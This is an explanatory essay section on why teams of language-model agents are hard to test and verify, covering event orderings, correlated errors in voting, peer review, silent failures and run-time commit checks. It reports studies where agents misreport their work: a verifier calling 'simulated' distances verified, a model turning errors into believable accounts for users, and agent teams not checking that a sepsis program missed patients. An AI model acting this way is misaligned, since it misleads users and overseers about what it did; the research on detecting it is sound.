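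Language-model agents are harder to verify than the agents in these studies, because they have no list of rules to pool and no small set of states to search. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around them. Suppose a controller at the junction gives one vehicle at a time permission to enter, and each vehicle's motor software keeps the vehicle out without it. Engineers could prove that two vehicles never have permission at the same time. If each vehicle keeps its permission until it has left the junction, the forklift and the cart can't collide there, whatever their agents believe about each other.

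This proof also assumes, for instance, that the brakes work and that the controller can tell when a vehicle has left. It doesn't guarantee progress either. If the forklift breaks down in the junction, the cart will wait forever. The engineers could add a time limit, after which the controller gives the cart permission. But then the cart is safe only if the forklift has left by that time, which is another assumption about what a different agent will do.

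## Why conflicts make testing and validation unreliable

Engineers can't prove everything about a team of agents, so they also run the team and compare what it does with what it should do. In the warehouse, a tester might send an order for 60 units and check how the sales agent responds. But if the shelf records list 40 units and the sales records list 100, the tester has no agreed answer to compare the response with.

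### Tests without a right answer

According to O'Leary, testers can compare a knowledge base with other models, other knowledge bases, human experts or a gold standard (answers that everyone accepts as right). Without a gold standard, the result depends on which comparison the tester chooses. A sales agent that refuses the order passes if the tester trusts the shelf records and fails if the tester trusts the sales records.

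In O'Leary's example, a system that averages probabilities of 0 and 1 fails against both experts, but milder disagreements can have the same effect. Suppose a system passes a test if its probability is within $t$ of the expert's. If the experts give $p$ and $q$, any figure the system produces is at least $|p-q|/2$ away from one of them, so no system can pass against both when

$$|p - q| > 2t$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, no figure can match both experts if one gives 0.4 and the other 0.65. For arc 13 in the Pathfinder sample, the two pathologists gave "rare" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.80. Any figure differs from at least one of these by 0.395 or more, so a failed test on that arc is not evidence that the engineers made a mistake.

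Testers can learn more if the system stores each expert's knowledge separately, because they can compare each knowledge base with its expert and with the other knowledge bases. But they also have to validate the method that combines the knowledge bases, which O'Leary considers easy for simple averaging and potentially a lot of work for negotiation. If the builders merged the knowledge in advance, testers can still compare the result with each source, but the merged version may have a form that no source intended.

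In 1995, Brown, Nielson, O'Leary and Phillips tested competing knowledge bases as black boxes, using test cases rather than the structure of the rules. O'Leary reports that the cases were effective at exposing gaps and incorrect knowledge but difficult to generate for complex models. Gaps are probably easier to find than incorrect knowledge, since a tester doesn't need to know the right answer to notice that one knowledge base can't handle a case that another can. When two knowledge bases give different answers, a tester can't tell from the test cases alone whether one is mistaken or the two reflect different schools of thought.

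### The order of events

Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, a passed test covers only the sequence of events in that run. The sales agent may handle an order for 60 correctly if news of the leak arrives before the order, but wrongly if the news arrives afterwards.

Suppose three agents each take five steps, always in the same sequence. A run then has 15 steps. The first agent's steps can occupy any 5 of the 15 positions, the second agent's any 5 of the remaining 10, and the third agent gets the rest. The number of possible orders is

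$$\frac{15!}{5!\,5!\,5!} = \binom{15}{5}\binom{10}{5} = 3{,}003 \times 252 = 756{,}756$$

At one test a minute, trying them all would take more than 17 months, and that is for a single set of inputs.

Many of these orders are equivalent, because swapping two steps that involve different records changes nothing. The chance of finding a fault therefore depends on how many orders trigger it. Suppose a fault appears whenever the first agent's third step falls between the second agent's second and third steps, which happens in 60 of the 252 possible orders of those two agents' steps. If all orders are equally likely, ten random runs have a 93% chance of exposing the fault. If it appears only when all five of the first agent's steps fall into that gap, just one order triggers it, and the chance falls to 4%.

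The DynamoDB outage was closer to the rare case, since one program stalled partway through its work while another applied a newer plan everywhere. In real systems, some orders of events are also more likely than others. Such a stall may never occur on a quiet test machine, so a thousand passed tests can cover only the same few orders.

Language-model agents add a second source of variation, because the same input can produce different output. Even if each of the 15 steps had only two possible outputs, there would be about 25 billion combinations of order and output. Testers therefore have to repeat the same test, and even a run of successes doesn't prove the team is reliable, since a team that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

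Small delays can also grow. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), delaying one message by one second added about 1.3 seconds to the work of a simple two-agent team. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents act as a software company, the same delay added an average of 59 seconds and a median of 6.6 seconds. The average is much higher than the median because a few runs became much longer. Some of that increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

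Serializability, a guarantee that every run ends as though the agents had taken turns, would make testing far easier. With three agents, testers would have to consider only six orders, though they would still have to repeat each one because the output can vary.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Testers who have no known correct answer to check against often give several agents the same task and trust the result if the agents agree. N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the output, relies on the same idea. Voting adds reliability only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

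Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had programmers at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran a million tests on them. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. For example, if two programs each failed on one test in a thousand and their failures were independent, they would fail together on about one test in a million.

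Algirdas Avizienis, an advocate of the method, and former students disputed the result. They said their own experiments had turned out differently and argued that a better development process can keep failures independent. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a conjecture and needed evidence. Their experiment covered one specification, so it doesn't establish how strongly failures coincide in general, but it shows that separate authorship doesn't guarantee independent failures.

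Even a modest shared weakness greatly reduces the value of agreement. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1 time in 730. If half of each agent's errors come from a blind spot that all three share, a unanimous answer is wrong about 1 time in 17. With ten such agents, it is wrong about 1 time in 12, because adding agents makes it less likely that all of them will be right, but they still all give the same wrong answer when the shared blind spot affects them.

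*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models have made programs so cheap to produce. Versions from one model are unlikely to fail independently. In Heng's tasks with a hidden event, Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always made the same wrong assumption, so a group of Haiku agents would almost always have agreed on a wrong answer. They would do so less often in tasks that don't hide the deciding fact, and models with different training may share fewer mistakes.

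### Checking by fellow agents

Many teams include agents that review the others' work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treating just 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 on average. The agents therefore had to choose between the goals.

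The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. The single agent's average advantage across the models fell from 24 points to 4, and was no longer statistically significant, once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours.

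Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This was true whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, fellow programmers or the manager. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own assignment and leaves problems with the whole to others. These agents did not hold contradictory beliefs about the patients, but the same habit would leave a conflict between two agents' work undiscovered, because it lies outside both assignments. The explanation is weaker for their second programming task, a news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

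Reviewers can also fail to act on evidence that they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

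Wang and colleagues recommend an independent judge that reads the evidence the worker ignored, and estimate that such a judge could have addressed 74% of the failures. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a judge, and a language model did the labeling. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often successful teams also ignore contradictory evidence.

### Failures without a signal

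A knowledge conflict may produce no crash or error message to alert the tester, because a record of 100 units is as well-formed as a record of 40. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 runs in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment, reported in *When Messages Go Wrong*, by deliberately damaging, delaying or removing messages between agents. The 21% refers only to the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, of which 1,722 (20.7%) continued without any immediate sign of trouble.

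The share varied enormously with the type of fault:

| Fault | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Message arrives with content missing | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with altered meaning | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives or misses its deadline | 0% |

The overall 21% depends on how many faults of each type the researchers introduced, so it does not estimate how often real teams fail silently. The differences between faults are more informative because they show that failures are hardest to notice when the damaged message still looks normal. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure only because the task required that evidence. Its final answer was correct, so a test that checked only the answer would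 have passed it.

Adding a second route for the evidence helped far more than using a different model. Teams with an extra direct link to the deciding agent succeeded in 53% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for teams without one. The link carried the evidence as it was before the fault, so the benefit depends on the fault not affecting the second route.

Agents that use tools have similar trouble with plausible errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares faults that produce an error message with a fault that silently changes a returned value. Wang and colleagues report that agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

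Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in daily use that had 22 documented incidents over eight weeks, despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. The tests and checks kept passing during most incidents, and people looking at the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures. In the type of failure Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into a fluent, believable account for the user. This evidence comes from a single system, but from ordinary operation rather than planted faults. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 logged runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks.

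### Checks at the moment of action

Tests before release can't cover every order of events, so engineers also check agents' actions as they happen. Optimistic concurrency control does this at commit, when a change takes effect. The check must cover everything the agent read, not only the record the agent is about to change.

Suppose a warehouse must always keep at least one of its two cold stores running. Two agents each read that both stores are running, then one decides to switch off store A for cleaning and the other decides to switch off store B. If each commit rechecks only the record it will change, both commits pass because no other agent has changed that record, and both stores go off. If each commit rechecks everything its agent read, the second commit fails because the other store's record has changed.

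The full check makes the outcome the same as if the agents had taken turns, because an agent that passes it could have read everything when it committed and made the same decision. For a language model, this also assumes the same random choices.

Checking that nothing an agent has read has changed can block valid actions, because most such changes are harmless. An order for 60 units is still valid if stock falls from 100 to 95. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures this with 400 attempts per method. In one setting, 6.5% of attempts led to an unsafe change when there was no check. Rechecking the version of everything read prevented all of these but blocked a safe change in 21.2% of attempts. A cruder check, which used one version number for the whole system, blocked safe changes in 94.5% of attempts.

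Checking only whether the action is still allowed avoids many of these false alarms but misses other problems. Heng compared the two approaches in the telephone-support experiment, which had 222 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's work ended in the failure that each test was designed to provoke:

| What changed | No checks | Checks when the agent acts | Checks that track reads and results |
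|---|---|---|---|
| The action stopped being allowed | 14 of 34 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| A fact the agent had read | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The agent's completed change was undone | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Ordinary checks were enough in the first case because they enforced the rule that was at risk. They failed when something undid the agent's completed change, because they ran only when the agent acted. Agents averaged 0.07 with these checks and 0.00 without any, but scored 1.00 with Heng's harness, the surrounding software that kept track of the change. Heng notes that any program that monitored the completed change should do as well. The harness rejected no correct actions in the unaltered tasks, though there were only seven of these tasks.

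### What run-time checks miss

A check is unreliable when it measures something other than what it is meant to limit. In Heng's first attempt to enforce a shared budget, the guard made no difference in 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit applied to commands. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

A check can also become outdated when the rules change. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which new rules required extra approvals. Software that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. Software that had the new rules but lacked the additional information needed to apply them blocked 2,618 valid actions. Version checks don't solve this, because they only detect changes to the records they track, and a new rule can make an untracked record relevant.

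Comparing values can miss a change as well. In another of Heng's simulations, someone reissued a source document with the same figures, so work that cited the old version was out of date even though every number still matched. Checks on current values approved the outdated work in all eight cases, while checks that also recorded which version each result came from always rejected it.

Comparing agents' records doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. In Heng's example, an instruction cuts a team's budget to $5,000, but nobody enters the instruction. Every agent's record still lists $10,000, so the records agree and every check passes.

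Detecting a problem does not help if the agent ignores the warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines warnings attached to suspicious results from online services. Agents often mentioned the warning and became less confident, but still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of cases. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced that rate to 18.2%.
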